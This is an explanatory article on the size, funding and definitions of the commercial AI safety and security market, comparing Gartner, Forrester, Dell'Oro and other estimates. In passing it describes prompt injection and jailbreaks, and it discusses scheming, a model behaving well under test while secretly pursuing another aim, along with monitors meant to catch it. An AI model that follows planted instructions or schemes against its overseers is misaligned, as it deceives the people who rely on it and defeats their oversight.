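# The size, funding and growth of the commercial market for AI safety and security

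## What is sold in this market, and what does "market size" measure?

Companies in the commercial market for AI safety and security sell tools and services meant to make AI systems secure, reliable, well tested or compliant with rules. Most of the market grew around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which businesses have been building into customer service, programming and office work since late 2022. A typical customer is a bank that does not want its chatbot to give illegal investment advice. AI laboratories that want outsiders to attack a new model before release are less typical customers.

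AI safety, in the broad sense, is work to stop AI systems causing harm, from everyday product failures to catastrophe. Some people use the term only for preventing catastrophe, and vendors more often label their products "security", "governance" or "assurance", so people disagree about which firms belong in the market.

### The products

One product in this market is the guardrail, software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model while it runs, and blocks or changes what breaks a rule. When a customer types a question, the guardrail scans it before the model answers, then scans the answer before the customer sees it. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the manual for a service from Amazon's cloud arm, lists what a buyer can switch on: filters for hate, violence and attempts to manipulate the model, a list of forbidden topics, masking of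 personal data, and a check for answers that the source document does not support. Nearly all these products address prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them.

Companies also worry about AI that they did not build. Employees paste customer lists and source code into outside chatbots without telling anyone, which the industry calls shadow AI. Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology purchases, uses the term "AI usage control" for software that addresses this problem. *AI Usage Control Reviews and Ratings*, part of the firm's Gartner Peer Insights directory of products and customer reviews, defines it as software that identifies which outside AI tools staff use, applies the company's rules on sharing data, and filters sensitive content in real time.

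AI agents bring a different problem because they can read mail, alter a database or deploy code with little supervision. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists open questions for buyers: how to tell an agent from the employee it works for, how to give it the least access its task needs when nobody can fully predict the steps it will take, and how to trace an action back to the person who authorised it. The products resemble the systems companies use to manage staff accounts, extended to software that makes its own decisions. Microsoft's Agent 365, for example, keeps a register of a company's agents and controls what they can reach.

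An AI governance platform records an organisation's AI systems, applies the organisation's policies to them and produces evidence of compliance. The mandatory features in Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings* include an inventory of AI systems with their owners and purposes, approval steps for new ones, an audit trail, and a file of test results and risk assessments. Organisations buy these platforms largely for legal reasons. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) argues that companies must now be able to show compliance continuously, not just on a single date. CybExer's *AI Assurance Platforms* (2026) points out that running such a platform does not make a company compliant with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. CybExer sells simulated environments for testing, so it has an interest in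 the gaps that governance software leaves, but the law supports its claim, since the duties apply to the AI system and its provider, whatever tool keeps the records.

Audits and advice depend more on people. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) classes them as AI assurance, its term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) separates the consulting, training and procedures that suppliers sell from their technical tools for assessing systems. Larger providers tend to audit a system's whole life cycle and write tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tend to review the client's governance at a higher level.

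Evaluations and red-teaming make up most of the technical side. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, usually against a fixed set of tasks. Red-teamers instead try whatever might make the system fail. Vendors increasingly sell this testing together with guardrails. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Application Security Reviews and Ratings* describes a category of products for applications and agents that the buyer has built itself. These products combine security testing, continuous monitoring of where the company's AI is exposed, and live defence.

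Finally, AI laboratories buy data to train models to behave safely. This data includes dangerous requests paired with the answers a model should give, people's ratings of alternative answers, and records of successful attacks. Much of the price covers skilled labour, which the seller recruits and checks.

### Sellers and buyers

Gartner's directory lists both startups that sell little besides AI security products, such as HiddenLayer, Lasso Security and Noma Security, and established security and networking companies (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Akamai, F5) that have added AI products to a much older range. Who leads depends on the product. Gartner (2026) expects large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and AI gateways because both extend systems that customers already own. An AI gateway is a checkpoint for all traffic between a company's applications and its AI models. Many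 startups are entering application security and usage control.

Consultancies sell the audits and advice, as well as services for other firms' software. Microsoft's partners, for example, offer workshops, assessments and managed services for Agent 365. Cloud providers sell guardrails and testing alongside the models they host. TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft do this. The AI laboratories have begun to sell in this market too. When OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a startup whose software red-teams AI applications, it said that automated security testing would become a native part of Frontier, its platform for building agents.

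Most buyers are security, privacy and compliance teams at companies that deploy AI. DSIT found that demand was most developed in sectors that are sensitive to risk and used to scrutiny, and that specialised assurance firms sold mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceutical companies. AI laboratories buy tests and data, partly because Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, as CybExer explains. Governments also buy in this market. Imperial College London discusses outside assurance of AI for British defence and security, where the state is the customer.

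Much safety work is never sold. Laboratories employ their own safety researchers, banks test their own models, and Promptfoo's core software is open source. No count of spending or revenue measures this work directly.

### What the money measures count

Published figures for the market's size are based on at least eight measures. Some are flows, which are amounts over a period, and others are stocks, which are amounts on a given date.

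An invented company, Plover, shows how much these measures can differ. Plover sells guardrails by subscription at $50,000 a year. It began 2026 with 40 customers and ended it with 80, growing at an even pace, so its sales for the year were about $3 million. That year it spent $1.2 million on cloud computing, rent and other goods and services from outside suppliers. Investors have put in $40 million since the company began, including $25 million in a 2026 round that valued it at $200 million. Plover claims in its sales presentation that 20,000 companies could use a guardrail.

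| Measure | What it counts | Flow or stock | Plover, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user spending | What buyers pay vendors for a category of product in a year | Yearly flow | $3 million |
| Revenue | Sales that a company books over a year | Yearly flow | $3 million |
| Annual recurring revenue (ARR) | Yearly value of subscriptions in force on a given date | Stock: a yearly rate, read on one day | $4 million |
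| Gross value added (GVA) | Value of output minus bought-in goods and services | Yearly flow | $1.8 million |
| Venture funding | Money investors pay for shares in young companies | Flow within a year; a running total since founding | $25 million; $40 million in all |
| Valuation | Price of the whole company at the latest share price | Stock | $200 million |
| Total addressable market | What sellers would earn in a year if every possible customer bought | Hypothetical yearly flow | $1 billion |
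| Number of firms | Companies that fit a definition on a date | Stock | 1 |

A journalist could truthfully call Plover a $200 million company or a $3 million business. The larger figure needs the most care because nobody has paid it. Investors bought one eighth of the company for $25 million, and the valuation applies the same price to the other seven eighths. They paid fifty times ARR because they hoped the company would grow. Real firms show the same spread. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* cites PitchBook figures showing that Promptfoo had raised about $22 million and was valued at about $119 million. Neither figure measures what its customers were paying.

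The rows of the table cannot be meaningfully added together because they count some of the same money. The money end users spend is the same money sellers report as revenue. When Plover spends venture funding on another startup's software, that money is counted again as the other startup's revenue. A valuation set just after a funding round already includes the cash from the round.

Even adding up a single measure, such as revenue, across firms can count money twice. Suppose a consultancy buys a testing tool for $200,000 and uses it in an audit that it sells for $1 million. The two firms' revenues sum to $1.2 million, although the final customer paid $1 million. Gross value added (GVA) avoids this by subtracting what each firm bought from other firms, which makes it useful to governments that want to compare an industry with the whole economy. It also makes an industry look smaller than revenue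 does. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, which covers British AI firms of every kind, put the revenue of 5,862 firms at £23.9 billion and their GVA at £11.8 billion.

Overlapping categories also cause double counting in larger market figures. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner warned in an August 2026 note that its figure for "AI-amplified security", meaning AI that improves ordinary cybersecurity products, is a subset of its information security forecast and should not be added to it. Another post on the blog passes on a similar caution about Gartner's total for all AI spending, which includes both chips and the servers they ship in.

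Spending can also change when use does not. In December 2024 Amazon cut the price of its guardrail's content filters by 80%, to $0.15 per 1,000 units of text, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). A customer who kept filtering the same amount of text paid a fifth as much, which looks like a collapse in demand in a spending forecast. Some protection is free, such as the word filters listed in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*. Bundles also make spending harder to measure. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month alone, or $180,000 a year for 1,000 users, but Microsoft also includes it in a larger package, so an analyst has to decide how much of the package price to count as AI security.

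Product directories are a poor way to count the firms in this market. In Gartner's usage control list, one company, Oximy, has three of the fifteen entries. The application security list includes an entry described as cryptocurrency trading software.

### Growth rates and estimates

Analysts usually state growth as a compound annual rate, the steady yearly rate that would carry the first figure to the last:

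(end / start)^(1/years) − 1

If spending rises from $100 million in 2023 to $800 million in 2026, it grows eightfold in three years. The cube root of 8 is 2, so the annual growth rate is 100%. Dividing the total rise of 700% by three gives 233%, which is too high because each year's growth builds on the year before.

The compound rate does not show how growth varied from year to year, and it depends on the measure used. Revenue in the British AI sector grew at a compound rate of 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, but it rose by 34% in the first year and 68% in the second. Over the same two years, the number of firms grew by 36% a year and GVA by 79%. The rate also tends to be higher when the starting figure is small. Plover, for example, doubled its ARR by signing 40 customers.

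Few people can observe the size of a young market directly, so most published totals are estimates. A top-down estimate takes a share of some larger total. For example, Gartner (2025) predicted that "guardian agents", AI products that review, monitor or block the work of other AI systems, would take 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. This method is quick and can cover products that barely exist yet, but it multiplies two uncertain numbers, which compounds the uncertainty. If the agent market could be worth $50 billion to $100 billion (invented figures), the estimate for guardian agents runs from $5 billion to $15 billion, a threefold range.

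A bottom-up estimate adds up figures for identifiable companies. A sceptic can check these companies one by one, but finding them in the first place is difficult. Governments normally sort companies by official industry codes. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study methodological annex* explains that AI has no code of its own, so researchers had to draw up a taxonomy and match firms to it. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies economic statistics technical report* (2026) also builds its totals from company-level data because the codes represent such fast-changing activities poorly.

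It is less reliable when the market includes a large firm that sells many things. Eighty companies like Plover have a combined revenue of $240 million. If one security company with $10 billion of revenue is added, the total depends mostly on a guess about how much of that $10 billion comes from AI products. The market is $440 million if the share is 2% and $740 million if it is 5%. An analyst who counts all of the company's revenue gets more than $10 billion.

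## Which companies count as AI safety companies?

Plover, the invented guardrail company, is easy to classify because it sells only guardrails. Most real firms are harder to classify. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026), a web page advertising a set of market slides, lists ten kinds of AI safety company, from a website that ranks chatbots by popular vote to firms that detect faked voices on calls to banks. Researchers who worry about AI catastrophes would remove much of that list, and a security analyst would remove a different part of it.

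A narrow definition includes only firms whose main product secures, tests or governs AI systems. A broad definition also includes general security, data or software firms that sell such a product or use the "AI safety" label.

### Securing AI and AI for security

Securing AI means protecting AI models, applications and agents, and the way staff use them, from attack, leakage and misuse. An example is a prompt-injection filter on a bank's chatbot. AI for security means using AI to improve ordinary cybersecurity products, such as a firewall that uses machine learning to spot intruders. That firewall would be just as useful to a bank with no chatbot. Gartner makes the same distinction, according to Tarre's *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* (2026).

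People often use "AI security" to mean both protecting AI and using AI for security. *AI Security Market Report* (Berthoty, 2025) sorts the products sold under that name into four uses. Three protect AI: controlling what staff paste into AI tools, checking the infrastructure that models run on, and defending AI applications while they run. The fourth is AI for security, such as software that summarises alerts for a security team or scans code for flaws. The report leaves out compliance software, which Berthoty considers a smaller use that matters less to security engineers.

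Merging AI for security with securing AI inflates totals because AI for security is far larger. Gartner's May 2026 forecast of all AI spending has a single line for "AI cybersecurity", worth $51.3 billion that year (Gartner, 2026). That is almost exactly the sum of two other Gartner figures: $48.5 billion for AI-amplified security, its name for AI for security, and $2.8 billion for securing AI. Anyone who quotes the $51.3 billion as the amount companies spend on protecting their AI gives a figure about eighteen times too high.

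Software Strategies Blog makes a subtler version of the mistake in *Gartner’s AI security forecast exposes 162x services growth* and the posts around it. In June 2026 Gartner added securing AI to a line of its information security forecast called "Other Security Software", and the blog then called the whole line the securing AI segment. That line is forecast to reach $37.6 billion in 2030, but the blog elsewhere gives Gartner's 2030 figure for securing AI alone as $16.4 billion, so more than half of the line is something else.

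### Gartner's AI TRiSM label

AI TRiSM, short for "AI trust, risk and security management", is Gartner's label for a group of governance, monitoring and security tools for AI. According to her Gartner staff profile, Avivah Litan started the firm's work on AI TRiSM, and demand has been strong since the launch of ChatGPT.

The label is older than ChatGPT. Le announced in *Arize AI Listed In 2021 Gartner Market Guide* that Gartner had listed Arize, which sells software for monitoring models, as an "explainability" vendor. Explainability tools show why a model reached a decision, such as turning down a loan. In October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT's release, Gartner (2022) put AI TRiSM among its ten strategic technology trends for 2023. It cited its own survey in the US, the UK and Germany, in which 41% of organisations had experienced a privacy breach or security incident involving AI.

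By its 2025 edition, Gartner's market guide described four layers of technology. Palo Alto Networks' *A Guide to AI TRiSM* shows what each layer does with an example in which an employee asks their company's AI assistant to summarise a confidential document about a merger.

- **AI governance** supplies the record of the assistant: which model it runs on, how risky the company thinks it is, and which uses the company has approved.
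- **AI runtime inspection and enforcement** checks the request, the document and the draft summary for leaks, errors and forbidden content. Each check produces a risk score. The software combines the scores, then releases the summary, blocks it or sends it to a person for review.
- **Information governance** determines whether the employee may see merger documents at all. If not, the request stops before the model reads anything.
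- **Infrastructure and stack** covers the servers, isolated environments, gateways and logs that the other layers depend on.

Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)* describes the top two layers as new to AI and partly merging into a market of their own, and the lower layers, information governance and infrastructure, as traditional technology applied to AI. Including the lower layers widens the definition a great deal. A company that has spent years classifying documents and controlling access to them can call itself an AI TRiSM vendor once its product also governs what an AI assistant may read. Even sellers can have trouble telling what the framework covers. Palo Alto Networks places identity systems and data-loss prevention inside the information governance layer, but also describes identity controls and data protection as foundations outside the framework.

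Gartner has since introduced narrower categories. In October 2025 it named "AI security platforms" as one of its trends for 2026 (Gartner, 2025). Cato Networks' introduction to Gartner's report explains that these platforms combine AI usage control, for the outside tools that staff use, with AI application security, for the systems that a company builds. In February 2026 Gartner published a market guide to guardian agents, which are AI products that monitor other AI systems. Holistic AI quotes Gartner's definition of them as a blend of governance and runtime controls within AI TRiSM.

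Gartner's August 2026 estimate of the securing AI market covers application security, usage control, governance platforms, gateways and a category called "other securing AI". The first four correspond roughly to the top two TRiSM layers, though gateways also partly cover infrastructure. Securing AI therefore looks narrower than AI TRiSM, but it is hard to tell by how much, because "other securing AI" makes up 48% of the 2026 total and Gartner's announcement doesn't list the products in it. That category may well include some data-security products.

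Vendors use the TRiSM label as an endorsement. Lasso Security (2025), a startup, announced that Gartner had named it a representative vendor. AvePoint, a data-management company, introduces the framework to its customers in *What You Need to Know from Gartner's 2025 TRiSM Report* (2025). IBM's page *Gartner® Market Guide for AI TRiSM* uses the label to sell a security product and a governance product together, although it also carries a notice that Gartner endorses no vendor. Noxys, another seller, counts 52 vendors in the 2025 guide. A listing in the guide identifies a firm as an example of the category but doesn't indicate how much of its business depends on AI.

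Berthoty objects that the label has "flattened the important distinctions between tools", especially which problem each vendor solves. He also finds that older products already do much of what the startups offer. Firewall companies, for instance, quickly learned to monitor which chatbots employees use. On his account, the number of firms that meet the wide definition can rise quickly without any new companies, because an established vendor can qualify just by adding a feature.

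### Assurance, governance and other labels

"Responsible AI" is a poor basis for counting firms because it refers to principles, such as fairness and accountability, rather than products. Palo Alto Networks describes AI governance as the policies, approvals and records that put such principles into practice, and AI TRiSM as the technology that enforces them while a system runs. Committees and lawyers inside a company do much of the work of AI governance. Market figures include only the part that relies on purchased software or outside advice.

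AI assurance, as the British government uses the term, overlaps with AI TRiSM but includes auditors and advisers, whereas Gartner defines TRiSM as technical capabilities. A consultancy that reviews a hospital's diagnostic model and writes a report is therefore an assurance firm, but it does not clearly fit within TRiSM. A guardrail belongs to TRiSM's runtime layer, but it is not obviously assurance because it blocks bad answers without assessing the system.

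Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, uses the term "AI systems security" to cover models, applications and agents, along with their prompts, memory and use of tools, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*. Dell'Oro includes red-teaming, guardrails and security for agents, and separates these from the wider field of AI security and governance. A governance platform such as Credo AI's would probably fall outside Dell'Oro's category, although Gartner counts such platforms as securing AI. Dell'Oro finds nearly 60 vendors and Gartner's TRiSM guide includes 52, but the two firms were counting different things, so the similarity is not evidence that either count is right.

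### The researchers' meaning of "AI safety"

Alignment researchers study how to make capable AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Many of them use "AI safety" mainly to mean preventing catastrophe, including humans losing control of systems more capable than their makers. They often worry about danger from the model itself, which might behave well during tests while secretly working towards another aim. Researchers call this scheming. Most security products are instead designed for dangers that come from hackers or careless employees.

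Some of these researchers suspect that companies use the word "safety" for its prestige. In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment. He argued that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to overstate how much their projects helped it. In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob (2023) defined the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. One tactic she listed is using "safety" to mean other qualities the public might want, such as an AI being unbiased and not hateful. She worried that companies would have less reason to do expensive safety work if they could earn approval with a label.

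Neither essay is about guardrail vendors, and their criticism applies to these vendors only in part. A company that sells leak prevention under that name misleads nobody, but confusion arises when an investor lists the same product under "AI safety" on a slide and a reader mistakes the total for money spent on avoiding catastrophe.

A commenter on Vaintrob's essay objected that nobody knows the right approach to AI safety, so outsiders cannot check a company's safety work the way they can check its carbon emissions. He described a researcher who takes near-term harm seriously, thinks the arguments that AI could cause human extinction are flimsy, and works on making today's systems less dangerous. He argued that this person is making AI safer, and that the accusation of safety-washing could become a "bludgeon" against anyone with different priorities. Vaintrob agreed that she did not want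 that, but maintained that reducing sexism in a chatbot and preventing extinction are different aims, even when one team pursues both. The commenter liked her suggestion of calling work on preventing extinction "existential safety", a term that the researcher Andrew Critch had already recommended in reply to Scholl.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to settle part of the argument by measuring whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable models. They gave 26 chat models a general capability score based on their results on a dozen ordinary tests, including mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. The score was the single combination of results that varied most between models (the first principal component), and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared each safety benchmark with this score using Spearman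 correlation, which is 100% when two rankings of the models agree perfectly and zero when they are unrelated.

Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, where an AI judge grades conversations. For comparison, ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. A developer can therefore raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

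The finding concerns research benchmarks, and the models are now old. A low correlation also does not make a benchmark good. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and still found serious technical and conceptual weaknesses. Selling a "safety" test is therefore weak evidence that a company does safety work in the researchers' sense.

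### Do commercial products help with catastrophic risk?

*The case for AGI safety products*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, argues that some products for current AI systems can also help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Hobbhahn expects it to be a scaled-up version of current systems. If so, tools for testing and monitoring today's agents would need only adjustment later. Apollo studies scheming by AI models and has begun building tools to monitor coding agents.

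He also argues that some solutions carry over from one problem to another. A well-calibrated monitor built to catch one kind of failure can be adapted to catch others. Access controls that stop thieves and dishonest employees would also restrain a misaligned model. His examples of companies with suitable products include Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools for understanding what happens inside models, and Gray Swan, which red-teams models.

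In the longer version of *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn concedes that leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) are in many ways a separate problem from scheming, and that only some cases overlap. He also says the argument should not persuade anyone who thinks AGI safety depends on theoretical breakthroughs. He considers monitoring the best candidate for a product that serves both purposes, but acknowledges that this is still unproven in practice.

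A reader who was thinking of building such monitors worried that a safety monitor might in practice just make AI reliable enough for businesses to use more of it. He suggested asking whether a company that cared only about money would build the same thing. The reply was that good monitors probably would make commercial AI more useful, but were unlikely to speed up the most advanced models, which hundreds of people already work on full-time. Hobbhahn's essay adds that founders who care about extreme risks would build better safety products than founders who want only profit. That is plausible, but it makes founders' motives part of the definition of an AI safety company, and no market survey can measure motives.

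In *AI safety needs startups*, Mawby and Landes take a broader view of which companies count. They compare AI to card payments, where all fraud eventually passes through a bank, but shops, payment processors and card networks can each stop some of it. Similarly, a user's request to an AI application passes through guardrails, routing software that sends it to a model, monitoring tools and the model's own safeguards. Mawby and Landes see every step as a chance to make the system safer. Apart's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* also takes a broad view and includes the reliability of deployed AI among the opportunities for profit-making safety work.

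One critic of Mawby and Landes argued that AI's mistakes are useful because they slow its spread, so fixing them brings the larger danger closer. Mawby and Landes answered that money and appeals to national security drive the race, whether or not the products work smoothly. Another critic argued that companies founded for safety almost always drift away from it. Mawby and Landes accepted Anthropic as the strongest example, since it began as a safety company and now speeds up frontier AI development, but said they knew of too few cases to call it a pattern.

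The advocates have a stake in the answer. Apollo is building products, Mawby is founding a company, and Landes works for BlueDot, which trains people to found companies. Still, the access-control example is convincing, because a limit on what an account can do works the same way whether a person or an AI is using it. A filter trained to recognise attackers' prompts is less promising, since a scheming model can cause harm without an attacker prompting it. A compliance file helps only if the rules it is meant to satisfy require tests for catastrophic risk.

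### Sorting the firms

The table applies the three definitions to nine types of firm. The last column shows whether the product plausibly helps keep very capable systems under control or prevent catastrophic misuse.

| Type of firm | Narrow definition | Wide definition | Researchers' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection filter (Guardrails AI) | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Data-security company (Cyberhaven) | No | Yes | No |
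| Automated penetration tester, attacking ordinary networks | No | Only if it also tests AI or uses the label | No |
| Red-teaming company, attacking AI models (Gray Swan) | Yes | Yes | Mostly yes |
| Interpretability company (Goodfire) | Yes, if inspecting a model counts as testing it | Same condition, or if it uses the label | Yes |
| Model-ranking service (LMArena) | Yes, if ranking by preference counts as testing | Same condition, or if it uses the label | Mostly no |
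| Software for managing AI compliance (Credo AI) | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Software that uses AI to do compliance work (Norm Ai) | No | Only if it uses the label | No |
| Deepfake detector (Reality Defender) | No | Only if it uses the label | Mostly no |

Researchers disagree about whether a prompt-injection filter counts as AI safety. Mawby and Landes would count it as one layer of defence among several. Hobbhahn's test would require it to produce methods that also work on dangerous behaviour by the model, so a filter that only recognises known attacks would fail.

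LMArena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, evaluates models, but its rankings record which answers people like. The correlation that Ren and colleagues found suggests that these rankings reflect general ability at least as much as safety. Researchers readily accept Goodfire as an AI safety company, but its field, interpretability, has no obvious place in Dell'Oro's list of products or Gartner's four named segments. New Market Pitch expects interpretability to matter for designing and fine-tuning models as well as for safety testing, so a Goodfire sale may have little to do with safety.

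Penetration testers break into systems at the owner's request to find weaknesses, and how to classify them depends on the target. Software that uses AI to attack a company's website is AI for security, but the same software is securing AI when the customer points it at a chatbot. A firm that sells both can't be classified properly until it splits its revenue between the two. Compliance software is similarly ambiguous. Credo AI helps a company keep its AI within the rules, while Norm Ai turns regulations into AI agents that do compliance work. New Market Pitch puts both companies in one category. It also includes deepfake detectors, which mostly protect people from AI that somebody else is using.

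Acquisitions can change how a company is classified. Protect AI, whose main business was testing models, met the narrow definition until Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of the company in July 2025. Palo Alto Networks is a large general security company, so it meets only the wide definition. Such a deal lowers the narrow count by one firm, even if customers keep buying the same product.

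## How large do analysts say the market is, and why do their figures differ?

In August 2026 Gartner forecast that buyers would spend $2.835 billion on securing AI that year, $4.783 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. It broke down its 2026 and 2027 figures by type of product. We calculated the 2025 column below by dividing each of Gartner's 2026 figures by one plus its growth rate, which gives a total of $2.835 billion / 1.83, or about $1.55 billion.

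| Segment | 2025, implied ($m) | 2026 ($m) | Growth in 2026 | 2027 ($m) | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 279 | 508 | 82.1% | 851 | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | 232 | 433 | 86.6% | 749 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | 155 | 275 | 77.4% | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 139 | 251 | 80.6% | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other securing AI | 744 | 1,368 | 83.9% | 2,292 | 67.5% |
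| Total | 1,549 | 2,835 | 83.0% | 4,783 | 68.7% |

Gartner published these numbers four months before the end of 2026, so even the 2026 column is partly a forecast.

Gartner's undefined category, "other securing AI", is 2.7 times as large as the biggest named segment in 2026. It makes up 48% of the total in each year from 2025 to 2027, although the market triples over that period. Gartner may have set the category as a fixed proportion of the total, which would make it a guess about spending that nobody has itemised, but three years of figures are too few to be sure. Without this category, spending comes to about $805 million in 2025 and $1,467 million in 2026.

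Gartner's paid forecasts extend further ahead. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* puts the firm's 2030 figure at $16.4 billion. Growth would slow from 83% in 2026 to about 61% in 2028, then average 46% in 2029 and 2030.

### Four Gartner totals for 2026

Gartner also publishes much larger totals that a hurried reader could take for the same market.

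| Gartner category | Spending in 2026 | Multiple of securing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Securing AI | $2.8 billion | 1 |
| AI cybersecurity | $51.3 billion | 18 |
| All information security | $247.5 billion | 87 |
| All AI | $2,596 billion | 916 |

The 2026 figure for AI cybersecurity is the sum of the figures for securing AI and AI-amplified security, and the same is true in other years. In May, Gartner forecast that AI cybersecurity would be $86.0 billion in 2027. Subtracting the $4.8 billion for securing AI leaves $81.2 billion, the figure Software Strategies Blog reports for AI-amplified security that year. The match suggests that Gartner barely changed its forecast for securing AI between May and August.

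Subtraction also gives a rough figure for 2024. According to Software Strategies Blog, AI cybersecurity grew by 140% in 2025 to $25.9 billion, so it was worth about $10.8 billion in 2024. AI-amplified security accounted for $10.0 billion of that, leaving about $0.8 billion for securing AI. On Gartner's numbers, that market roughly doubled in 2025.

Securing AI makes up 1.1% of information security spending in 2026. It comes to about $1 in every $900 of all AI spending, but this comparison is less fair because it makes companies look more careless than they are. Infrastructure takes 55% of the AI total and is mostly paid for by technology companies and cloud providers, and the total counts some chips twice. Spending on AI software, at $453 billion, is a better comparison because a bank that buys a guardrail is protecting an application. Securing AI equals 0.6% of that amount.

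Ordinary revisions to broader spending totals can be larger than this whole market. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner raised its figure for all AI spending in 2026 by $74.8 billion between May and July, which is 26 times its estimate for securing AI. Exchange rates alone reduced Gartner's information security total by $788 million between June and September, more than a quarter of what it expects companies to spend on securing AI.

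### AI governance: $492 million or $275 million?

In February 2026, Gartner forecast that spending on AI governance would reach $492 million that year. In August, it put 2026 spending on AI governance platforms at $275 million, 44% less.

The two figures may cover different things. "Spending on AI governance" could include advice or general compliance software as well as platforms. The February announcement doesn't make clear what the $492 million covers, because its title refers to "AI Governance Platforms" but it also describes $1 billion by 2030 as "total compliance spend". Alternatively, Gartner could have cut its forecast, or moved some products into "other securing AI" when it drew up the August categories.

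The growth rates suggest that the two figures differ in scope. In February, Gartner said spending would pass $1 billion by 2030, which requires growth of about 19% a year from $492 million. The August figure grows by 77% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. An analyst who cut the starting figure by almost half would not usually also more than triple the growth rate, but if the February figure covered a wider range of older products, it would naturally be both larger and slower to grow. This is an inference, because neither announcement explains the difference.

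Forrester, another firm that advises technology buyers, predicts in *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* that spending on off-the-shelf AI governance software will reach $15.8 billion in 2030. This is more than fifteen times Gartner's February threshold of $1 billion and almost as much as Gartner's 2030 forecast for all spending on securing AI. Forrester's figure is 7% of the AI software spending it expects, which implies a total of about $226 billion. Gartner expects $1.21 trillion in AI software spending that year, so Forrester expects a much smaller AI software market but a much larger share of it going to governance.

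Working back from Forrester's forecast at 30% a year gives a 2024 market of about $3.3 billion, four times the rough Gartner figure for securing AI that year. Forrester probably counts a lot of software that companies already used to manage data, models or compliance.

### Dell'Oro's forecast from near zero

Dell'Oro Group expects the market for AI systems security to grow from "virtually zero" to nearly $8 billion by 2030, ISE Magazine reports. Its figure is lower than Gartner's $16.4 billion partly because Dell'Oro leaves out governance.

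The starting points are harder to reconcile. Gartner puts companies' spending on AI application security alone at $508 million in 2026, and Dell'Oro itself counts nearly 60 vendors. If each earned $3 million a year, like the invented company Plover, their combined revenue would be about $180 million. An analyst might round that to zero beside $8 billion, but it would be harder to justify doing the same with $508 million.

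Dell'Oro's forecast starts near zero, so it cannot be based on past growth. Dell'Oro instead ties the market to companies' spending on AI systems, which it expects to approach $400 billion by 2030. Its forecast implies that about 2% of that spending would go to security. A 4% share would roughly match Gartner's forecast, and there is little evidence yet for choosing one share over the other.

### The commercial reports on AI TRiSM

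Many other figures come from publishers that sell market reports on a wide range of subjects. Several use Gartner's AI TRiSM label. Grand View Research sells *AI Trust, Risk And Security Management Market Size, Share & Trends* for $4,950 for one user. Market Glass, formerly Global Industry Analysts, publishes *Artificial Intelligence Trust, Risk and Security Management* (2025), and Global Market Insights publishes *AI Trust, Risk and Security Management Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026). Technavio, The Business Research Company, Market Research Future and MarketsandMarkets also publish estimates. SecurityWorldMarket's *Market for securing AI set to balloon to $11.61 billion by 2031* reports the MarketsandMarkets forecast.

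| Source | Starting figure | Final figure | Stated growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technavio | about $1.9 billion (2024, implied) | about $6.2 billion (2029, implied) | 26.4% |
| Global Market Insights | $2.04 billion (2024) | $24.45 billion (2035) | 25.4% from 2026 |
| Grand View Research | $2.34 billion (2024) | $7.44 billion (2030) | 21.6% from 2025 |
| The Business Research Company | $2.49 billion (2024) | $5.49 billion (2029) | 17.1% |
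| Market Glass | $2.5 billion (2024) | $7.7 billion (2030) | 20.5% |
| Market Research Future | $20.29 billion (2024) | $173.68 billion (2035) | 21.6% |
| SecurityWorldMarket | $3.09 billion (2026) | $11.61 billion (2031) | 30.3% |

Technavio advertises only the increase in market size, $4.29 billion between 2024 and 2029. If the market starts at x billion dollars in 2024 and grows by 26.4% a year for five years, then x(1.264⁵ − 1) = 4.29, which puts the 2024 market at about $1.93 billion.

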